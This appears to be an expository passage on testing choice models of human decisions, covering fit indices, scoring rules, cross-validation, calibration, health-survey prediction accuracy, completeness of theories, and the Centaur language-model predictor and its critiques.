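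History matching doesn't show which of the remaining values are more probable, so it can't give a probabilistic forecast. It works well as a first step to narrow the search before ABC estimates how probable the remaining values are. O'Gara and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to the epidemic simulation Covasim in *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching*.

### Different rules, same totals

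Neither method can determine *a* and *b* from the 12% share alone, because the logit gives that share for every pair with *a* + 0.12*b* = −1.99. The table shows what three of these pairs predict if a subsidy adds 0.5 to the utility of an electric car.

| Effect of others (*b*) | Constant (*a*) | Share now | Eventual share with subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.99 | 12% | 18% |
| 3 | −2.35 | 12% | 25% |
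| 4 | −2.47 | 12% | 67% |

Errors in different parts of a choice rule can cancel out in a total of thousands of decisions. Even a model that matches several years of totals may have the wrong rule, because a steady rise in car ownership could come from people copying their neighbours or from falling prices drawing in less enthusiastic buyers. The difference matters to a government, because giving cars to a few households on each street would set off a chain of purchases only if people copy their neighbours.

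Researchers therefore need to test the competing rules on patterns that they didn't use for fitting and that the rules predict differently. If people copy their neighbours, electric cars should cluster on particular streets more than income and other shared characteristics would explain. Subsidising the cars on randomly chosen streets would be a stronger test, since only copying would raise uptake among the recipients' friends on unsubsidised streets.

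Checks in practice are often weaker. *Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion* (2016) describes a simulation of the spread of water-saving technology in a city. Its makers calibrated it on the first quarter of 2006 and compared it with actual adoption in the next two quarters. This tests the model on new data, but a straight line through the recent trend might have passed the same test. Surveys like the one on self-driving cars instead vary other people's choices separately from the price, which gives a direct estimate of *b*. However, what people say they would do if their friends had such a car is as hypothetical as any other survey answer.

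## Testing predictions on new choices and real behaviour

A choice model can exactly match the survey answers it was fitted to and still mispredict the choices of people who weren't in that survey. It can also predict new survey answers well but mispredict how people use a clinic or railway once it opens. Fit to the original survey, prediction of new survey answers and prediction of real behaviour are separate tests, and most published papers report only the first.

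### Fit to the survey itself

The usual measure of fit is McFadden's likelihood ratio index, often written ρ²:

index = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model) / (log-likelihood of a benchmark).

A model that gave every observed answer a probability of 1 would have a log-likelihood of 0 and an index of 1. In the clinic survey, the log-likelihood is −134.6 for the fitted model and −138.6 for coin tossing, so the index is only 0.03.

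The index is very low even though the model matches both observed shares, 60% and 40%, exactly. No model that uses only the price and the waiting time could do better. The index is low because the choices were close. If 90% of people had chosen clinic B at £20 and 10% at £30, the same exact match would give 0.53. The index depends on how predictable the choices are as well as on how good the model is, and part of its distance from 1 is irreducible error, which no model can remove.

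The index also depends on the benchmark. *Discrete choice models' ρ2* (Mokhtarian, 2016) discusses the two common ones. One gives every option an equal chance, and the other gives each option its observed overall share. Suppose 90% of commuters drive, and a model gives everyone a 90% chance of driving, whatever the fares and distances. Its index is 0.53 against equal chances and 0 against observed shares. If a paper doesn't name its benchmark, readers can't tell from a high index whether the model explains anything beyond the overall shares.

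Extra coefficients never lower the log-likelihood, so a more complicated model always seems to fit at least as well. *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights* (Muñoz, Hess and colleagues, 2026) defines an adjusted index that subtracts one unit from the log-likelihood for each coefficient. This halves the clinic model's index to 0.015. The model's exact match to the shares is no evidence for it either, because two coefficients can match any two shares.

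### Counting correct predictions

Many researchers also report the percentage of choices a model predicts correctly, taking the option with the highest probability as its prediction. The clinic model predicts B at £20 and A at £30, which is right for 120 of the 200 people, or 60%.

This measure ignores how confident the model was. Parady gives the example of three models that assign the chosen option probabilities of 34%, 50% and 90%. If each model gives that option its highest probability, all three get the same score. The log score, which is the average logarithm of the probability given to the chosen option, differs between them. So does the Brier score, which sums the squared gaps between each option's probability and the outcome (1 if chosen, 0 if not) and averages these sums over choices. The table applies all three measures to models that favour the same clinics as the fitted one,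 but with different degrees of confidence.

| Probability given to the favoured clinic | Correct predictions | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.67 | 0.48 |
| 99% | 60% | −1.85 | 0.78 |

The model that gives 99% is far worse than coin tossing, which has a log score of −0.69, but the percentage correct doesn't show this. Under both of the other scores, a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. The log score penalises confident mistakes more heavily, and it becomes infinitely bad if someone makes even one choice that the model gave a probability of zero.

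The percentage of correct predictions is particularly misleading for uncommon choices. If 12% of people use a new service, the prediction that nobody will use it is correct for 88% of people, but it doesn't help a manager decide how many staff to hire.

*Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models* (2021) nevertheless used the percentage of choices predicted correctly, because many machine-learning methods predict a single option without giving probabilities. That is a fair reason when comparing such methods, but the method with the highest percentage won't necessarily be the best at forecasting how many people will take the bus.

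Muñoz and colleagues suggest keeping the part of the machine-learning approach that shows which options a model mixes up. They group people by chosen option, then average the probabilities the model gave to each option within each group. In the clinic survey, the model gave an average 52% chance of choosing B to people who chose B, and an average 48% chance of choosing B to people who chose A, so it barely distinguishes the two groups. Muñoz and colleagues found that models with similar log-likelihoods can have quite different tables of these averages.

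### Holding out whole people

Researchers test predictions on new answers by holding back some of the data when they fit the model. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into five parts, fit the model to four and predict the fifth. They repeat this until each part has served once as the test, then average the log scores.

When each person gives several answers, all of that person's answers should go into the same part. In the earlier example, where half of all patients choose the faster clinic 90% of the time and the other half 10%, one answer from a patient predicts the next with 82% accuracy, but a new patient is equally likely to choose either clinic. If the researcher divides the answers among the five parts individually, most of each person's answers end up in the fitting data. A flexible model can then identify people by their age, income and postcode, and it may get more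 than 80% of the held-out answers right even if it predicts new patients' choices no better than chance.

*Modeling Stated Preference for Mobility-on-Demand Transit* (2018), a comparison of machine learning with logit models, split its data by individual answer, so the same person's answers could be used both to fit a model and to test it. It cites several earlier studies that did the same. This test suits a shop that wants to predict its regular customers' next purchases. A health service planning for the general public needs the stricter test, in which the model predicts the choices of people whose answers were not used to fit it.

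Models usually score worse on held-out data than on the data used to fit them. Suppose 200 new people answer the clinic cards, and 55% choose B at £20 and 42% at £30. These shares are well within sampling error of the original ones, but the model's log score falls from −0.673 to −0.687. Coin tossing scores −0.693, so the model keeps less than a third of its advantage. A model with many more coefficients could easily lose all of it.

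### Whether 70% means 70%

Predictions are reliable if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and a good log score doesn't guarantee this. To check reliability, the researcher sorts the held-out people by predicted probability, divides them into groups and compares each group's average prediction with the share of its members who chose the option. The invented example below has 1,000 people and a new service.

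| Average predicted probability | People | Predicted users | Actual users | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 36 | 18% |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 72 | 36% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 128 | 64% |
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 164 | 82% |

The model correctly predicts 500 users in total, but its probabilities are too extreme. People with a predicted probability of 10% are nearly twice as likely to use the service as predicted. Dividing every utility by about 1.45 would correct all five rows, so the scale is too large. The error at 10% is too big to be due to chance, which would rarely move the share by more than four points with 200 people. The 36% in the second row could be due to chance.

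Brathwaite (2018), in *Check yourself before you wreck yourself*, recommends about ten groups of roughly equal size. Using more groups leaves fewer people in each, which makes the observed shares noisier, while using fewer groups puts people with quite different probabilities together.

Reliability isn't enough by itself. A model that gave each of the 1,000 people a 50% chance would be perfectly reliable but wouldn't help identify the users. Researchers should publish the log score alongside the table.

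### Simulating the survey from the model

Another check, which Brathwaite develops in detail, is to generate many imaginary surveys by drawing an answer for every respondent from the fitted model's probabilities. The computer counts some feature of each one. If the real survey's count falls far outside the range of these counts, the model is missing something.

Suppose 100 people answer both clinic cards, and 40 of them choose clinic B both times. The basic logit gives clinic B a 60% chance on one card and 40% on the other and treats the two answers as independent, so it predicts that 24 people will choose B twice. The chart shows how 1,000 simulated surveys would typically turn out, with each block representing about 20 surveys.

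| People choosing B on both cards | Simulated surveys | |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 10 | █ |
| 15–19 | 135 | ███████ |
| 20–24 | 409 | ████████████████████ |
| 25–29 | 345 | █████████████████ |
| 30–34 | 92 | █████ |
| 35–39 | 8 | |
| 40 or more | 0 | ← the real survey |

The model matches both shares exactly but still can't produce the survey's results, because it leaves out people's lasting tastes. A mixed logit, which can include those tastes, could produce those results. Counting how many people chose B on each card would not have revealed the problem, because the model has to match those totals. Any logit with a constant for every option but one also has to match the overall shares, so checking them reveals nothing either.

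Brathwaite applied such checks to a well-known 1998 model of how 4,654 households chose between vehicles with different fuels. He redrew the coefficients for each simulation to allow for their standard errors, which widens the range of simulated results. In the real data, 835 households chose a regular car that cost two cents a mile to run, more than in 96% of the simulated surveys. That result alone is weak evidence of a fault, because dozens of checks will produce a few like it by chance. But for sports utility vehicles, the observed relationship between price and choice clearly differed from the simulated one. Brathwaite reports that fixing the faults changed the model's policy conclusions substantially.

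### How rarely researchers test

Parady, Ory and Walker (2020), in *The overreliance on statistical goodness-of-fit and under-reliance on model validation*, reviewed 226 transport papers published from 2014 to 2018. Of these, 92% reported measures of fit, and 64.6% derived a policy-relevant quantity from the model, such as the value of travel time. Validation of any kind appeared in 18.1%, and most of those papers used held-out data from the same population. Nine papers, about 4% of the total, tested the model in another time or place or on data collected by another method.

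The 2022 review by Parady and Axhausen covers the same years but counts uses of significance tests instead of validation, so it doesn't show whether validation has become more common since. Dixit, Cats and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model using smartcard data*, still describe validation as rarely done.

Some researchers reply that they want to understand travel behaviour, not predict it. Parady answers that if a model fits chance patterns in one sample, its coefficients will be misleading as well as its predictions. That seems right, at least for the many papers that recommend a policy.

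### The BART forecast

Even perfect cross-validation is weak evidence of what will happen after a change. If respondents assume that more expensive clinics give better care, the held-out respondents assume it too, so the model predicts their answers well. Its error appears only when a clinic raises its price and patients can see that the care is the same. *Causal Inference in Travel Demand Modeling (and the lack thereof)* (2017) therefore argues for testing models on data from after someone has changed the variable of interest. One of its examples is McFadden's work on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the rail system around San Francisco.

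McFadden's team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, before the trains could affect their habits, and interviewed the same people again in 1975. The standard tool at the time, the gravity model, predicted flows between districts from their size and the travel time between them. McFadden instead modelled individual choices using details such as the distance to a bus stop. In Access (2002), a transport magazine, he compared the team's forecast with how people actually travelled to work:

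| | Forecast | Actual | Forecast minus actual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast for BART was about 15%, which McFadden attributes to loose gravity-model calculations and some boosterism.

The BART forecast is rightly a famous success, but its near-perfect figure makes the model look more accurate than it was. The forecast for buses was more than a fifth too high. McFadden wrote that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and so underestimated the importance of reaching stations by car or bus. Errors of this kind happened to cancel out in the BART total, but they might not in a city with different stations or in a forecast of the effect of a new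 station car park.

Dixit and colleagues fitted a model of route choice to smart-card records from Amsterdam before a new metro line opened, then used it to predict journeys afterwards. Most of the coefficients changed after the line opened, but the original model predicted the new journeys about as well as a model fitted to them. It was more accurate for the share of each type of transport than for particular routes. A version that allowed for overlap between routes fitted the earlier data better but did not clearly improve the predictions.

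### Health surveys against real choices

In *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025) found 14 health studies that compared a survey model's predictions with real choices, ten of which had enough data on individuals to pool. They report sensitivity, the share of people who took up a service whom the model had predicted would do so, and specificity, the share of people who declined whom the model had predicted would decline. They also report the area under the curve, which summarises both and runs from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for perfect prediction. The table also gives the results of a 2018 review by Matthew Quaife and colleagues, with 95% intervals for specificity.

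| | 2018 review, 6 studies | 2025 review, 10 studies | 2025 review without one team's 3 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88% | 89% | 85% |
| Specificity | 34% (23–46%) | 52% (32–72%) | 39% (22–58%) |
| Area under the curve | 0.60 | 0.81 | not given |

Much of the higher specificity, which Zhang and colleagues see as a sign of progress, comes from one Dutch team led by Esther de Bekker-Grob, as the last column suggests. Sensitivity ranged from 28% to 99% and specificity from 6% to 94%. Sampling error explains very little of this variation, so a planner can't assume that a new survey will perform like the average one.

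Hypothetical bias is one reason models are bad at predicting who will decline an option. In a Scottish study of heart-health checks in pharmacies, the model predicted that 109 of 133 people would have the check, but only 39 did.

Specificity can be low even when nothing is wrong with the model. Suppose 92% of people accept a screening test, and a model correctly gives half the people a 98% chance of accepting and the other half 86%. Everyone's most likely choice is to accept, so the model predicts no decliners. Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is zero, although every probability is right. In a 2022 Dutch study of bowel cancer screening, 520 of 568 people took part, and the model identified three of the 48 who didn't. Its predictions were 90% correct, slightly worse than assuming that everyone would take part. Specificity, like the percentage correct, depends only on which choice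 the model rates most likely. A reliability table would show whether the probabilities themselves were wrong.

Real choices also depend on influences missing from the survey card. Zhang and colleagues mention partners, doctors and the emotions of the moment. These influences don't always reduce uptake. In a Singapore hospital, models underestimated how many women would have an epidural during childbirth, perhaps because it is hard to imagine the pain while filling in a questionnaire.

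Surveys about prevention, such as vaccination, had higher sensitivity than surveys about treatment, and surveys in clinics had higher specificity than those elsewhere. Longer surveys with more features were not necessarily more accurate. Specificity was higher for models in which noise and tastes differed between people and the appeal of refusing varied at random. Only de Bekker-Grob's team used these models, so the team's other practices could explain the result.

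The team's own experiment gives the models some support. De Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues (2019, *Are healthcare choices predictable?*) gave about 1,200 people cards on flu vaccination and another 1,200 people cards on bowel cancer screening, and varied the number of options per card at random. Models that allowed for differences in noise and taste predicted total uptake correctly, whatever the number of options on the cards. The most flexible model, used with three-option cards, predicted individual choices best and got more than 93% right. This is impressive for flu vaccination, because predicting that everyone would accept would have been right only 63% of the time.

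For bowel cancer screening, the 2019 model identified 25 of 33 decliners, while the 2022 model identified three of 48. The 2022 model didn't let the appeal of refusing vary randomly between people. Someone who keeps ticking "neither" on the survey cards probably tends to refuse things, and a model that can estimate this tendency from their answers should identify more decliners. It would help less in predicting the choices of people who never took the survey, which is what a health service usually needs to do.

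None of the 14 studies tested whether people made the same trade-offs in reality as on the choice cards. One result suggests they may not. A model of Dutch patients' choices predicted that 58.5% would have breast cancer surgery at a hospital known for its high quality of care. Only 21.7% did, and most patients went to nearby hospitals.

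## How close a model can come to the limit that noise sets

Suppose 70% of people answer a question with A and the rest with B. A model that knows only the question can be right at most 70% of the time, which it achieves by always predicting A. If it predicts probabilities, it does best by giving A a 70% chance. Its log loss, which is the log score without the minus sign, is then

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.611.

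Coin tossing has a log loss of 0.693. Of this, 0.611 is irreducible error, because no theory that predicts from the question alone can get below that loss.

A model that gives A a chance of about 58% has a log loss of 0.640. McFadden's index compares this with a loss of zero and comes out at only 0.08. But no model could have removed more than 0.082 of the coin's loss, and this one removed 0.053, or about 65% of what was possible. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, call this share the model's completeness:

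completeness = (loss of a simple benchmark − loss of the model) / (loss of the benchmark − lowest possible loss).

### Estimating the limit from repeated answers

Nobody knows the true choice probabilities, so researchers estimate the limit by asking many people the same questions. They record the average answer to each question in a lookup table and use it to predict the answers of people who did not contribute to it. The table contains no theory of choice, but with enough answers per question its error comes close to the irreducible error.

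A table of past answers falls short of the limit when it is built from few answers. Error here is the average squared gap between the predicted probability of A and the answer, counting A as 1 and B as 0. If people choose A 70% of the time, the lowest possible error is 0.21, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.25. A table built from ten earlier answers averages 0.231, so it closes just under half of the gap. A decent theory could beat this table and seem more than 100% complete when measured against it.

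Fudenberg and colleagues applied the method to 179 students in Zurich, who had stated, for each of 50 gambles, the sure amount they valued equally. The table compares four ways of predicting these amounts. Cumulative prospect theory, the modern version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory, treats gains and losses differently and allows that people may distort probabilities.

| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
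|---|---|---|
| The gamble's average payoff | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory removes only about a third of the benchmark's error, but a model could remove hardly any of the rest without more information about the people making the choices.

A theory's error can also be close to the limit when its completeness is low. Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to make up sequences of eight coin flips and tried to predict the last flip from the first seven. Guessing had an error of 0.25, the best existing theory 0.2492 and the lookup table, which sets the limit, 0.2441. The theory's error was only 2% above the limit, but its completeness was 14% because it misses patterns in the flips people invent.

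### Why the limit moves

The limit depends on the information the model is given. Suppose the 70% comes from two equally large groups, one choosing A 95% of the time and the other 45%. A model that is given each person's group can reach a log loss of 0.443. A model that predicts 70% for everyone is 100% complete when the limit is based on the question alone, but 33% complete when it is based on the question and the group.

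Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the Zurich students into three groups by their answers to five of the gambles. The lookup table's error on the other gambles was then 55.45, compared with 65.58 without groups. The comparison is rough because the two tests didn't use exactly the same gambles and people, but it shows that some of the "irreducible" error came from lasting differences between people. Similarly, the 86% of variance that Wang and Wilson called random may include causes they didn't measure.

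A model can also score high because it is flexible, like the clinic model that matched both of its survey's shares exactly. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports restrictiveness alongside completeness. To measure restrictiveness, a researcher generates many artificial sets of answers and checks how badly the model fits them, and the clinic model would fit them all perfectly.

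*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several other settings in which economic theories are nearly complete, including gambles with three prizes and average cooperation in repeated games. Most of these experiments cover a narrow family of questions, and a theory that is nearly complete on those questions may do much worse on a wider range.

### Competitions to predict choices between gambles

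Choice prediction competitions test models on a wider range of gambles. The organisers publish people's choices in some problems, and entrants predict how often people chose each option in others. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2018 competition, which had 210 problems for fitting and 60 for testing. Some were classic paradoxes, and in some people weren't told the probabilities. People chose repeatedly, with feedback.

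The organisers scored each of the 20 entries by its equivalent number of observations. The winner scored 23.7, so a researcher would have to watch about 24 people before the average of their choices predicted the next person's choices better than the model did. The best entry without machine learning came second, with 22.7, and the only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th, with 15.2. The ranking at the top is uncertain, because 14 entries did not do significantly worse than the winner.

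The winner and the runner-up both relied on BEAST (best estimate and sampling tools). In this theory, people combine each gamble's average payoff with a few outcomes they imagine drawing from it. The winner fed BEAST's prediction and 13 features based on its assumptions into gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones.

Plonsky and colleagues also compared theories on 48 test problems with known probabilities and no feedback. Deterministic prospect theory predicted the observed shares with a root mean squared error of about 37 percentage points. The error was 14 points for a version with noise and 10 for BEAST. Adding noise to prospect theory improved its predictions far more than replacing the noisy version with BEAST did.

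In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) test the winning model, BEAST-GB, on two large data sets. It predicted better than dozens of behavioural theories and better than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also predicted choices in unfamiliar experimental settings better than direct extrapolation from people's choices in other settings.

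### Ten thousand gambles

Neural networks need far more data than the competitions supplied. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, collected over 240,000 judgements on more than 13,000 pairs of gambles from people online. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used 9,831 of these pairs, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier set. They fitted networks with progressively fewer restrictions and measured how often each one predicted the majority's choice on pairs not used for fitting.

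| What the network can learn | Agrees with the majority |
|---|---|
| Any utility function, within expected utility theory | 81.4% |
| Any utility function and any distortion of probabilities | 82.3% |
| Anything about the two gambles | 84.8% |
| A mixture of two utility functions and two distortions | 84.2% |

The biggest gain in accuracy came from letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other offered. *To predict human choice, consider the context* (2021) identifies the assumption that people value each gamble in isolation as the main weakness of popular theories such as prospect theory.

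The mixture in the last row is much easier to interpret than the unrestricted network. Its weights on the two utility functions and the two distortions depend on the pair of gambles. When one gamble is better in every respect, the mixture does not use the utilities and predicts a tremble, meaning a fixed probability of choosing the worse gamble.

The traditional theories predicted better than the networks when data sets were as small as those in earlier experiments, and fell behind only as the data grew. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small data sets may have kept psychological theories simpler than human behaviour.

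Their unrestricted network only estimates the best possible performance, because another model might predict better. This is a practical concern, since BEAST-GB has outperformed neural networks. The full data set has about 18 judgements per problem. If these are independent, sampling error could typically put the observed share up to 11 points off in a problem where 70% of people would choose A. The best networks in a later reanalysis missed the observed shares by 10 to 12 points, so sampling error may account for much of their remaining error.

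This helps explain an apparent contradiction. *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) notes that prospect theory left almost no reducible error in the Zurich data, while newer models cut its error by nearly 50% on other data. The newer problems were more varied, but the two errors also measure different things. Suppose a model predicts a share of 60% when the true share is 70%. Measured on single answers, its average squared error is 0.22 and a perfect model's is 0.21, less than 5% lower. Measured against the true share, its squared error is 0.01 and a perfect model's is zero. Completeness avoids some of this confusion because it leaves out the error that no model could remove.

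### Noise that belongs to a data set

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, tested whether networks trained on choices in one set of gambles could predict choices in another. One network was trained on data from a 2015 competition, in which 446 people in Israeli laboratories faced 150 problems. Its predictions of choice shares were off by about 7 percentage points on the competition's test problems, but by 17 on the large online data set. Networks trained on the online data predicted those choices well and the laboratory choices less well.

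Online choices were closer to 50–50 than laboratory choices, especially when one gamble was plainly better. Thomas and colleagues suspected noise, so they kept the laboratory network and added the assumptions that some online participants guessed and that the others answered less consistently than people in the laboratory. The error on the online data fell from 17 points to 12, and the added noise explained more than half of the difference between the data sets. The same change made predictions of the laboratory choices worse, as expected if the extra noise came from the online participants.

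The limit therefore depends on who is answering and how carefully. If 95% of attentive people avoid a gamble that is worse in every respect, and a fifth of online participants guess, the share of online participants who avoid it falls to 86%, and the lowest possible log loss doubles from 0.20 to 0.40. A model could be 100% complete on the online data partly because it had learned how often people guess there. Peterson and colleagues' fixed error rate for gambles that are worse in every respect may partly describe inattention, and would then be too high for attentive people.

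### Games

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) did a similar study of games in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They generated 2,416 games in which two players each choose between two options, and collected 93,460 decisions from 4,900 people. Participants got no feedback between games, so the results describe how people play a game they had not seen before.

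Zhu and colleagues rated models on a scale of completeness where random play scores 0% and a neural network scores 100%. Nash equilibrium scored 24%, and a model with noise, risk aversion and one step of reasoning scored 82%. A player who takes one step responds to an opponent assumed to pick at random, and a player who takes two steps responds to an opponent who takes one. Completeness rose to 97% when a network set the noise and the depth of reasoning separately for each game. It was still 96% when only the noise varied and every game used two steps of reasoning.

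These percentages would be lower if the network fell short of the true limit. They also depend on the choice of games. In Fudenberg and colleagues' data on games with three options each, a theory that assumes a mix of players who reason to different depths was 68% complete for games in which no option was always worse than another, and 97% complete for games in which one option did far better than the rest against a random opponent.

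Zhu and colleagues conclude that people choose less accurately in more complex games. Their index of complexity combines features such as the number of reasoning steps needed to find the equilibrium and how much the payoffs vary. In a follow-up with 500 new games, people took longer over games with a higher index (a correlation of 0.23) and were less sure that they had chosen well (0.24). These correlations are weak but support their conclusion.

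The models use pooled answers, however, so differences between players could look like difficulty, as in Si's snack data.

### Centaur

Each of these models covers one type of task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built *Centaur*, a single model for many types, from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They wrote out 160 psychological experiments in plain language, including gambles, memory tests and slot-machine games, together with what each participant chose. The collection, called Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then trained added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the model's size, to predict the participants' choices.

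Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on 10% of the participants in each experiment, whose data they had held back from training. They also tested it on experiments outside the training data. One was a game about travelling on magic carpets, which the training data had in a version with spaceships. Another had three slot machines, whereas the closest training experiments had two. A third involved logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training data. The table shows the average log loss, so lower is better.

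| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the actual answer a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It predicted choices better than they did in all but one experiment. When Binz and colleagues had it play three of the games, feeding its own choices back in, the results resembled those of real players. In one slot-machine game it earned about as much as people did and explored uncertain options to a similar degree.

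These figures don't show how close Centaur is to the limit, which differs between experiments. Centaur also uses each participant's earlier choices to predict the next one, so its limit is lower than that of a model given only the question. Some of its advantage could come from people's habits, such as repeating or alternating their answers.

Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from sequences of earlier choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models after Xie and Zhu removed the task description, but in other tasks it did worse than those models without the earlier choices.

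Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a harsher test on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. They replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. A model that obeyed would have fitted the real choices very badly, but Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. It also beat them on all four with no instructions, and on two when given only the participants' answers. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

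Centaur did respond to the changes, though, as its predictions were significantly worse under every altered version than with the original text. The order to answer "J" is also an ambiguous test for a model trained to predict people, because the rest of the text still showed participants pressing other keys, and a good predictor had reason to expect them to continue. It would be more informative to give real participants the new instructions and check whether Centaur's predictions changed as their behaviour did. Liu and Ding say that their results don't invalidate the general approach.

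### Prediction without an explanation

A model with a near-perfect score can explain very little, and the lookup table is the clearest example. It is 100% complete by definition, but it contains no reason for any answer and can't predict answers to a question that nobody has answered yet. A score near the limit does mean that another theory using the same information can't predict these answers much better. A researcher who wants to improve on prospect theory for the Zurich gambles should therefore measure something new about the people, such as their response times, before looking for a better formula.

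The score doesn't show what causes the remaining variation either. In the 70% example, the people who chose B might prefer it or might have misread the question, and the best prediction is the same in both cases. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a related concern about treating Centaur's ability to reproduce behaviour as a sign that it works like a human mind.

An accurate model can still help researchers find an explanation by identifying predictable choices that a simple theory gets wrong. In an example from the published version of the Centaur study, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. One candidate rule was to pick the product with more positive ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule missed, in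 which people picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert had recommended it. When the researchers changed the rule to weigh the number of ratings against the experts' reliability, it fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.
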